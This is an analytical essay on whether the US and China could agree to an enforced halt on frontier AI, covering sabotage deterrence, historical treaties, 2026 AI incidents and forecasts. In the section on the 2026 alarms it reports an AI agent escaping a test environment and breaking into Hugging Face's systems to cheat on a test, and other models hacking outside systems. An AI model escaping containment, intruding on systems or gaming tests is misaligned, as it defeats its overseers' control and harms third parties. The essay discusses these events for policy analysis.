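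A limited response to a violation might save the agreement. If one country did a forbidden training run, the other could do one of the same size and then stop. Ronald Reagan did something similar in 1986, when he let American forces exceed the limits of the SALT II arms treaty, citing Soviet violations. But with AI, each run would add to the danger that the halt was meant to prevent.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft:

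- Each power could permanently shut off chips in the other's data centres.
- New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences.
- Important data centres could stand in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner left the agreement.

Remote off-switches on AI chips would work faster than sanctions and carry less risk of war than missile strikes. But each government would fear that the other might use them during a dispute about something else, such as Taiwan, and hackers might find a way to use them too.

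### Whether the threat of sabotage already deters a race

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers already restrain each other without a treaty. If one country were about to gain control of a superintelligence, its rivals would fear for their survival and sabotage the project first. They might secretly spoil its training runs, launch cyberattacks on it or, in the end, bomb its data centres. A country that expected this would hesitate to try. The three called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction.

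The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates that a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can fire back, D is the damage if that fails and I is the cost of the attempt. If π is 10% and I is negligible, the prize must be more than nine times the damage. Each side is therefore usually safer if it waits. In an AI race, waiting offers no such protection, because a rival that succeeds will dominate and a rival that loses control may destroy everyone.

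Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM never depended on retaliation. They compare it to American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, in which the attacker acts before the weapon exists. That answers the objection, but it also makes the record in Iran evidence about how MAIM might work.

The clearest example in *Superintelligence Strategy* of a line that a country must not cross is "intelligence recursion", its term for fully automated AI research. The paper acknowledges that most leading AI companies are planning for this, and that few people yet see building a superintelligence as a grave provocation. The claim that sabotage threats already deter a race therefore looks weak for now.

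Hendrycks and Khoja summarise a more basic objection from researchers at the RAND Corporation. A country that gives in to the threat of sabotage is certain to lose its project, while one that carries on loses it only if the sabotage works. If losing the project is the only penalty, carrying on is always at least as good as giving in. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its project, and that its defiance would justify stronger action. They also say that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence, but that point does not apply to a halt, which has to prevent it.

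Detection is another problem. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that chips and data centres are only rough signs of progress. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms. A government could miss a breakthrough, or it could see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race towards superintelligence carries these dangers, and that AI research without humans would probably take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to react. They are right that poor information is dangerous with or without MAIM, but a false alarm is more dangerous if both sides already plan to attack in response to a warning.

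Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about escalation. In *Against racing to AGI*, they expect AI companies to get better at resisting hackers and spies, perhaps with the help of AI, until only missiles still work as sabotage. A government might then fire at the wrong data centre because its rival had hidden the project elsewhere. They think sabotage could buy time in an emergency, but doubt that it could stop progress permanently, because algorithms would keep improving outside the large data centres. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, partly because they doubt that one country could get far enough ahead to provoke such an attack.

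A treaty would remove some of these weaknesses. A limit on training compute is a clearer threshold than recursion, and inspectors could settle many false alarms before anyone acted on them. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to such agreements, because states that fear sabotage have a reason to let others see what they are doing. Threats would be more likely to have this effect than actual attacks. Iran has shut inspectors out of the sites that its enemies bombed, and China or the United States would very likely do the same if attacked.

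## What kinds of event change governments' minds

Attacks tend to make governments shut inspectors out, but accidents and near-disasters have sometimes brought rivals to an agreement within months. Those agreements have usually been modest. Treaties followed the Cuban missile crisis, the Chernobyl accident and the discovery of the ozone hole, but none let inspectors into a rival's territory. The AI alarms of 2026 have so far led to a planned hotline and voluntary tests, but no limit on development.

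### Three shocks and the agreements that followed

| Shock | Groundwork already in place | What governments agreed | What they left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Four years of talks on a test ban | A hotline, and a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water (1963) | Underground tests and the size of arsenals |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | The IAEA and its voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents | Duties to report accidents that could cross borders and to help afterwards (September 1986) | How countries build and run reactors |
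| Ozone hole, May 1985 | A decade of research and a framework treaty | The Montreal Protocol (1987) | About half of CFC use, until later amendments |

During the Cuban crisis, messages between John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The hotline fixed that without either side giving anything up. A test ban was harder to agree on. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing one since 1958 but disagreed about inspections, because an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake. Two months after the crisis, Khrushchev offered up to three inspections a year, and the Americans came down to seven. Even after coming close to nuclear war, neither side would move further, so they left underground tests out of the treaty and no longer needed inspectors.

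Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. Soviet leaders had concluded that they backed down in the crisis because they were weaker, and one of their senior diplomats told an American official that it would never happen again. The crisis therefore led to both restraint in testing and a larger arms race.

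After Chernobyl, governments agreed within five months on two conventions, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on emergency help. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation before the Soviet government admitted the accident, so it could hardly deny that it was responsible or that other countries had suffered. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, which had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators mostly had to make existing advice binding. The conventions gave nobody the right to inspect reactors, and one of the other reactors at Chernobyl kept running until 2000.

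Chernobyl may also have made Soviet leaders more willing to accept military inspections. In September 1986 they agreed to let foreign inspectors check military exercises on Soviet territory, and gave up the right to refuse an inspection. But Mikhail Gorbachev had publicly offered on-site inspection of nuclear disarmament in January 1986, three months before the accident, so Chernobyl probably strengthened a change that had already begun.

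The ozone hole had even less to do with starting negotiations. Scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments signed the framework treaty two months before British researchers announced the hole. The discovery added urgency, although the hole's cause was still unproven when negotiators finished the protocol.

A better precedent for inspections is the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which exposed the weakness of an existing inspection system and led to the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Governments still took six years to agree on the new terms, and the countries that accepted the widest access were mostly ones without nuclear weapons.

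### Shocks that led to little or nothing

Anyone who studies only shocks that were followed by treaties will overestimate the effect of shocks. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to stricter American rules and voluntary international reviews, but no treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl, yet governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Covid-19 caused 15 million to 35 million extra deaths, but countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States stayed out.

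Cyberattacks are a closer comparison with AI. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The United States blamed the Russian military and later charged several of its officers, but no treaty limiting cyberweapons followed.

Even this longer list leaves out most near-disasters, especially those that governments kept secret, so it can't show how often a shock leads to a treaty. It does suggest that a disaster's severity is a poor predictor of the agreement that follows, since Covid-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl but led to a slower and weaker agreement. Chernobyl had a clear culprit, a trusted organisation ready to act and a remedy that placed little burden on governments. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed, and the United States and China have blamed each other for it.

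An AI halt would have no established inspectorate and no easy remedy. A clear culprit might also help less than it did after Chernobyl in 1986. Most governments could promise to report nuclear accidents without closing any reactors, whereas the United States and China would have to stop AI work that both consider vital.

### The AI alarms of 2026

| Alarm | Government action that followed | What it limited |
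|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April | Voluntary tests before release; talks on a US-China incident channel | Nothing |
| A reported flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, June | An American export-control order | Who could use two models, for less than three weeks |
| Break-ins by AI agents, July | White House monitoring, bills and calls for hearings | Nothing so far |
| Researchers' public warnings, September | A senator's inquiry and a voluntary accord with companies | Nothing by law |

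Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. American officials then considered testing such models before release, and an early draft of an executive order would reportedly have made testing compulsory (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). A later draft gave agencies up to 90 days for each review. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, partly because he did not want to weaken the American position against China (iTnews, *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*). The order he signed on 2 June asks companies for up to 30 days' access and rules out compulsory licensing (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Competition with China had weakened the response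 within two months, before the government had tested any model under the order.

Mythos had more effect on diplomacy. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over the model had prompted discussions about an emergency channel with Beijing. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the paper that American policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks with China on AI governance. The two countries' leaders agreed on the channel in September. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

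The American government acted much more forcefully in June. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the episode began when an Amazon researcher found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, but the company could not check users' nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The department lifted the last controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

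This order is the year's best evidence that the US government can stop a frontier product at short notice. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a series of such orders could become a system of rules before anyone has designed one. But the order only restricted access, so Anthropic could still train a more capable model. The government also treated foreigners as the danger, which is a poor basis for inviting foreign inspectors.

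The July alarm involved AI acting against its developer's wishes, which is closer to what advocates of a halt fear. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that an agent had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a test (FedScoop, *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) reports that the agent went unnoticed for days and that OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off. Anthropic then reported that its own models had broken into outside systems three times.

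Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House was "monitoring" the incident (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, 2026). By 6 August it had not published details of the voluntary tests. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden both blamed the president's ties to technology companies for the weak response (Reuters, *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue*, 2026). In Congress, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill to make developers build "kill switches" into their models, but it has not become law.

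The break-ins seem to have affected companies more than governments. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls (The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" that might make American laboratories more willing to slow down (Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

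Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of those employees, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Two days later, the Republican senator Josh Hawley cited the warnings when he opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the July break-in, according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. The warnings apparently helped revive interest in an event that was already seven weeks old.

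The Sanders–Casar bill to pause AI was announced the week before Coxon resigned, according to Common Dreams, so it was not a response to his resignation. Trump and the companies reached their voluntary accord at the end of September, after the resignation, Dario Amodei's essay and a summer of break-ins. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the accord.

### Restraint, a faster race or no reaction

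People who expect a visible accident to bring restraint can point to Chernobyl and to OpenAI's pause. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post whose writers favour a halt, explains why many accidents would not be enough. The accident must come early enough, be sudden and surprising, and make a strong impression. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a workable policy must be ready.

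The Hugging Face attack meets several of these conditions. It was sudden, it surprised many people, and OpenAI admitted that its agent was responsible. But few members of the public lost money, electricity or anything else they would notice, and the most readily available policy was the voluntary testing that officials had designed after Mythos. A worse accident might cause losses that the public noticed, but governments would still tend to choose whatever policy was ready and easy, which is one reason to develop inspection methods before a crisis.

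Shocks can also speed up a race. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. Within a year Congress had passed a large education act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled, according to *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Warnings from scientists can have the same effect. In 1939 Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one, and Roosevelt's government began to fund uranium research.

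An alarming event can make a halt less likely even if it makes leaders more afraid, as the worked example from game theory shows. If winning is worth 10 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a country stops wanting to break a halt that its rival is keeping once the risk of catastrophe passes 10%. Suppose a new model convinces leaders that the risk is 15% rather than 8%, but also that winning is worth 20. The threshold rises to 20%, so leaders who were two percentage points short of wanting a halt are now five points short. Mythos may have had an effect like this, since the skill that made it frightening also made it valuable to spies and armed forces.

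American politicians, including Trump and Mike Johnson, responded to the September warnings largely by talking about China. Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. If politicians react this way to warnings about American companies, they would probably react more strongly to an accident China had a part in.

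*Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that if a hostile country used AI to attack a power grid, the public would blame that country and demand better defences. A pandemic that someone created with AI's help might also do little to help advocates of a halt. Investigators could struggle to prove that AI was involved, and governments would want AI to help develop vaccines.

The third possibility is that AI becomes more dangerous so gradually that no single event prompts action. This is already happening with armed robots. Police drones have dropped tear gas and Ukrainian machines have captured a Russian position without infantry, yet neither led to a lasting international response. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls it a fantasy that small disasters will bring easy support for AI safety.

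A newsletter post also called *Warning shots* is more hopeful. It argues that politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at risk, whereas a single AI accident could kill them too. It says leaders who understood this would treat AI like a possible war. The post reports that concern has grown very quickly since the start of 2026, without any mass-casualty event.

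Leaders can become worried without a disaster. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. He spoke more often about reducing nuclear danger the following year, although a war scare in autumn 1983 probably mattered too. Governments also understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, which is the post's main comparison, but it is weaker than the post suggests because the United States responded by building them.

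All three possibilities can follow the same event, as the Cuban missile crisis shows. The most important factor seems to be whether leaders blame the technology or their rival. Americans tried to outdo Sputnik because it was a Soviet success, whereas Chernobyl was a failure that no other government wanted to repeat. An escaped AI agent that disrupted banks in both the United States and China would be more like Chernobyl, if Beijing believed that the agent had escaped and had not been released deliberately.

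Even that accident might lead only to better containment and faster warnings. To make governments want inspectors, an event would also have to show that they could not trust what developers or rivals told them, as the discovery in Iraq did. Exposing a large secret training project would show this, but it would also give the other country a reason to restart its own. The exposure would therefore help far more if an inspection system already existed and both governments preferred repairing it to abandoning it.

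### Signs that a government is moving towards inspections

Speeches about human control are weak evidence that a government has changed its mind, because a leader can give one without opening any data centre to inspectors. Allowing monitoring is better evidence, and the nuclear test talks of the 1980s provide examples. In July 1986, private American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site with the agreement of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1988, each government let the other's experts measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The two countries' 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests took effect in December 1990, with new inspection rules.

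An equivalent path for AI might include these steps.

| Sign | Why it would be informative | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A law lets officials investigate AI incidents inside companies | Foreign inspectors would need domestic officials with legal access | American proposals only |
| A government stops a training run because it is dangerous | The country gives up capability, not just foreign customers | No known case |
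| A government uses the incident channel to report its own country's accident | It admits a weakness to its rival | No known case |
| The two countries test inspection equipment together at a working data centre | Each learns what access would reveal | None announced |
| Officials bargain over the number and terms of visits | They have accepted the principle | No public sign |

The first sign that an event has changed a government's mind could be a domestic law, passed without any treaty. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a system in which an American agency could gather information about a serious AI incident and require developers to strengthen their security and safety procedures. An agency with those powers would learn much of what an international inspector needs to know. China's government already has more control over its companies,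 so a similar law there would be weaker evidence that it is willing to admit foreign inspectors.

The second sign would be more significant than the June order against Anthropic because it would affect development. It would be stronger if the company objected and no foreign threat was involved. A president who stopped an American training run while a Chinese one continued would show that, at least in that case, he feared the technology more than losing the race.

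*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods, which may be a modest start to the fourth sign. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach the Chinese government and companies. She suggested low-level official talks to share detailed technical information. Such talks would be evidence of movement towards inspections if experts from the two countries began testing equipment on each other's chips.

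The last sign is the strongest, but it is no guarantee. Khrushchev and Kennedy bargained over whether to allow three inspection visits or seven, then signed a treaty that provided for none. Progress can also be slow. The United States installed its first sensors near the Soviet test site more than four years before the resulting treaty took effect in 1990, and that treaty still allowed both countries to keep testing.

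## Forecasts of an enforced halt

Forecasters give the United States and China a 5% to 9% chance of agreeing to limit frontier AI before 2030. No published forecast covers exactly an enforced halt. Such a halt is harder to achieve than most of the agreements forecasters considered, so its chance before 2030 is probably no more than a few percent. For the mid-2030s, 5% to 20% is a defensible range, but nobody has good evidence for a particular figure within it.

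### The questions and the answers

Most of the figures come from two websites, Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus combines volunteers' predictions into a single forecast. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is the closest question to one about an enforced halt. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* includes two groups of questions about treaties that control or monitor AI. Its *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* covers a much weaker step.

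| Event | Probability | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three G7 countries join a new international AI safety organisation | 35% before 2029 | July 2026 | 86 (Metaculus) |
| The US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 26% before 2030, 40% before 2035, 50% before 2040 | August–October 2025 | 26 (Metaculus) |
| The US and China are party to such a treaty | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | August–October 2025 | 22 (Metaculus) |
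| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | 9% before 2029 | June 2026 | 144 (Metaculus) |
| The US and China sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 5% before 2030 | June 2026 | 110 (Metaculus) |
| An enforced international moratorium on frontier AI | 23% before 2034 | March 2026 | About 9 (Manifold) |

All these forecasts predate the researchers' warnings of September 2026, the agreement on an incident channel and the American midterm elections, any of which could have changed them.

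### Why similar questions get different answers

The 40% figure for 2035 is a poor guide to the odds of a halt, because a treaty that only monitors AI is far easier to agree to. If the two governments signed a treaty to tell each other about large training runs, it would presumably satisfy the second question in the table, even though both could keep training any model they wanted.

Some of the gap between the forecasts for signing a treaty and for being party to one also makes sense, because a government can sign a treaty and never ratify it. The United States and China both signed the ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, and neither has ratified it. If both groups of forecasters are right, there is a 15% chance that an AI treaty will have been signed but not ratified as of 2035.

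But the gap between forecasts of signing a treaty and being party to one used to be much wider. In January 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 59% chance that the US and China would sign by 2035. In July, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 30% chance that they would be party to one by then. The signing forecast fell to 40% within the year. Trump's return to office may explain part of the fall, but with about 20 forecasters, a few people joining or changing their minds can also move the result a long way.

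The two forecasts from June 2026 can be consistent even though the one with the later deadline is lower. That forecast is about a treaty, which would probably have to get through the Senate, whereas an agreement to limit frontier AI could be a promise between two presidents. Neither question's title mentions inspectors or penalties, so each figure probably overstates the chance of an enforced halt by its deadline.

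Manifold's rule is stricter about enforcement. The moratorium must be binding or enforced, and must either stop training beyond a set threshold or limit computing power tightly enough to prevent AGI. It must also be backed by monitoring, inspections, penalties or plans to shut down forbidden training. Either the United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all adopt it, or an American-led coalition must adopt it and commit to forcing it on everyone else, which would not require China's consent. The rule sets no minimum length, so a six-month pause with inspections would count, and one of the pauses in Plan A might too.

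Manifold's 23% also covers a longer period than the Metaculus forecasts. If the chance of an agreement were the same every year, Metaculus' 9% over two and a half years would grow to about 25% by the end of 2033, and its 5% over three and a half years would grow to about 10%. The longer period therefore explains some of the gap between the two sites. The assumption of a constant yearly chance is crude, because the odds could jump after an accident or a change of president.

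### What advocates and sceptics expect

Plan A, or something like it, has a 5–20% chance of happening by its authors' estimate, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who presented an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo recorded in late July. Kokotajlo also put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan does happen. The 5–20% range has no stated deadline and may be out of date, because Lawfare reported in August that Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

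Plan A lets AI development continue for most of its length, so both countries would give up less than under a halt. Plan A also says that a full halt would be hard to get support for. This implies that a lasting halt should be less likely than 5–20%. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the plan and came second of 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, wrote that the plan "isn't likely to happen" but was worth pushing for. Nate Soares of MIRI is more hopeful about a halt. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuaded leaders to shut everything down, which he believes "has a shot". Both comments appear in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

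Sceptics have mostly avoided numbers. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg came closest when they called the chance that a treaty would really limit frontier work in autocratic states "essentially zero". James Pethokoukis, who argues for faster technological progress in his newsletter Faster, Please!, doubts that governments will do much to delay AI. He points to the failure to regulate social media, the economic gains from AI, polarisation in Washington, the Trump administration's limited ability to run a major governance effort, and competition with China. But in his July piece *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, he conceded that prediction markets might be pointing to one.

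Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone AI, doubt that a treaty is feasible but think a deal is possible. Their company wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the American government in 2024. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview from October 2026, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a rogue AI to cause a deadly disaster, after which Trump would negotiate directly with Xi. He also says that the technology to check with confidence that China had stopped does not yet exist. If he is right, the two leaders could agree to a pause by telephone while the forecast about a signed treaty stayed near zero, but that pause would not yet be an enforced halt.

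### Multiplying the four steps

Another way to estimate the odds of a halt by the mid-2030s is to give each of the four political steps a probability and multiply the probabilities. The numbers below are illustrative, and each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

| Step | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Both leaders want an agreement | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| They settle on the same terms | 0.5 | 0.7 |
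| They admit each other's inspectors | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Someone stops countries that cheat or stay out | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| All four | 4.5% | About 21% |

The optimist's final answer is more than four times the cautious one, although no single difference between the columns is extreme. For the third step, a reasonable person could choose 0.5 because rivals so rarely accept inspectors, or 0.7 because leaders who had already agreed on terms would know what inspections involved. Multiplying the estimates compounds these small disagreements, so this method can't narrow the range much.

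The steps also tend to succeed or fail together, because a frightening accident could make all four easier. At a 2023 workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, participants estimated a 30% chance of US limits on training compute by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% otherwise. A catastrophe counted as moderate if it was serious enough to draw a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

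Suppose such an accident has a 50% chance of happening, and the optimistic column applies if it happens and the cautious column if it doesn't. The chance of a halt is then the average of the two results, about 12.5%. A forecaster who instead averaged the two columns at each step and multiplied the averages would get 10.5%. The error grows as the chances in the two cases diverge. If the steps had chances of 10%, 30%, 30% and 40% without an accident, and 80% each with one, the correct answer would be about 21%, but multiplying the averages would give 8%. Some accidents would reduce the chances of a halt, especially if each country blamed the other.

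Critics of such calculations argue that long chains of conditions make almost anything look unlikely. People hesitate to give any step a probability as high as 95%, and even eight steps at 80% each give only 17%. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. The first reaction of Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, to Plan A was similarly that too many unlikely things had to go right. Mowshowitz replies that whatever happens with AI will involve some unlikely events, and that any good plan to change the world has to cause a few.

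That reply is a fair defence of trying Plan A, but it doesn't make the plan more likely. A better objection is that the calculation covers only one route to a halt. The two countries might admit inspectors for a smaller agreement before either leader wanted a halt, or they might stop first and negotiate afterwards. Each extra route adds to the total probability. On the other hand, a detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is, because readers can picture each event leading to the next. Using only four steps limits the underestimate from missing routes and leaves out most of the detail that causes the overestimate.

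### Whether a treaty could arrive in time

The Bristol AI Safety Centre has studied whether the United States and China would have enough time to become alarmed and then agree to a halt that prevents superintelligence, while an agreement could still meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction. The latest forecasts from AI Futures Project suggest that they may have very little time.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

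Lifland and his co-authors rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. They also extrapolated several trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs and the speed-up that staff report. The resulting dates for a superhuman researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028.

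Such forecasts can change quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. By November, Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at a little under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. As of June, Metaculus forecasters did not expect the first general AI system until February 2033, but about 1,900 people had contributed to that forecast over several years, and some may not have updated their answers.

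The arms-control agreements described earlier took from nine months to more than a decade to negotiate. The INF Treaty took about two years and nine months once talks had resumed. If the United States and China began talks on limiting AI in January 2027 and took as long, they would sign around October 2029. That is more than a year and a half after the date that Lifland and his co-authors consider likely for a superhuman researcher. Neither country has announced such talks. Plan A has the same timing problem, since its deal comes in 2029 and its authors wrote it when they expected superintelligence in 2030. Their 5–20% estimate also predates the November forecast.

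A late agreement could still do some good, but inspections would be harder once a secret project could do research without people. Lifland and colleagues would therefore prefer the whole industry to pause first and governments to negotiate afterwards. Leaders could order a pause in days, but in Gan's example they would need a working inspection system within about a year, because a cheat could catch up by then. Shorter timelines reduce the odds of a traditional treaty more clearly than the odds of an emergency stop, because they might frighten leaders into acting sooner.

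### How far to trust these numbers

The Manifold prices deserve little weight. On 7 March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* page had six traders and showed a 9% chance of a US-China agreement to restrict frontier research before 2027. Three days later, the page had ten traders and the price was 6%. Between those dates, people bet about 500 units of play money across the page's five questions, half of what Manifold offers a new user to start trading. In May, another Manifold market showed a 25% chance of a joint US-China statement on a safety benchmark, but this was only the starting price because nobody had bet yet.

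Identical questions can also get very different answers. In mid-2025, 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance that one of those companies would pause all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, which resolved by the same rule, 57 traders had put the chance at 12%. None of the companies announced such a pause by the deadline. But OpenAI stopped training its most capable model eight months later, so the low forecast for 2025 would have been a poor guide to 2026.

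Traders also gain little by correcting long-range markets. Suppose someone in March 2026 was sure that the chance of a moratorium before 2034 was 5%, not the market's 23%. A bet against it would cost 77 and pay 100 if no moratorium happened, for an expected return of about 23% over nearly eight years, or less than 3% a year. People who think AI will kill everyone without a halt have even less reason to bet against one, since they expect to be dead if they win. Both effects could keep the price too high.

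More bettors generally make markets more accurate, as Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) points out. In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, several thousand people had put $6 million into a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power that month. No market on an AI halt is close to that size. The two Metaculus forecasts with more than 100 people are the best of the group. But those people have never seen a comparable agreement either, and nobody can check their accuracy on this kind of question until the deadlines pass.

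AI might eventually produce better forecasts of a halt. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions, such as how likely China would be to admit inspectors if it had already agreed on terms, and experts think they still trail the best humans on these. This matters for forecasting a halt because the last three steps in the decomposition are all conditional.

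Policy soon overtook one of the 2023 workshop's forecasts. Five or six people answered each question on average. They gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty on mutual transparency about large training runs by 2030, and only a 15% chance that reporting such runs would become compulsory by 2026. President Biden ordered American companies to report them in October 2023, within months of the workshop, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
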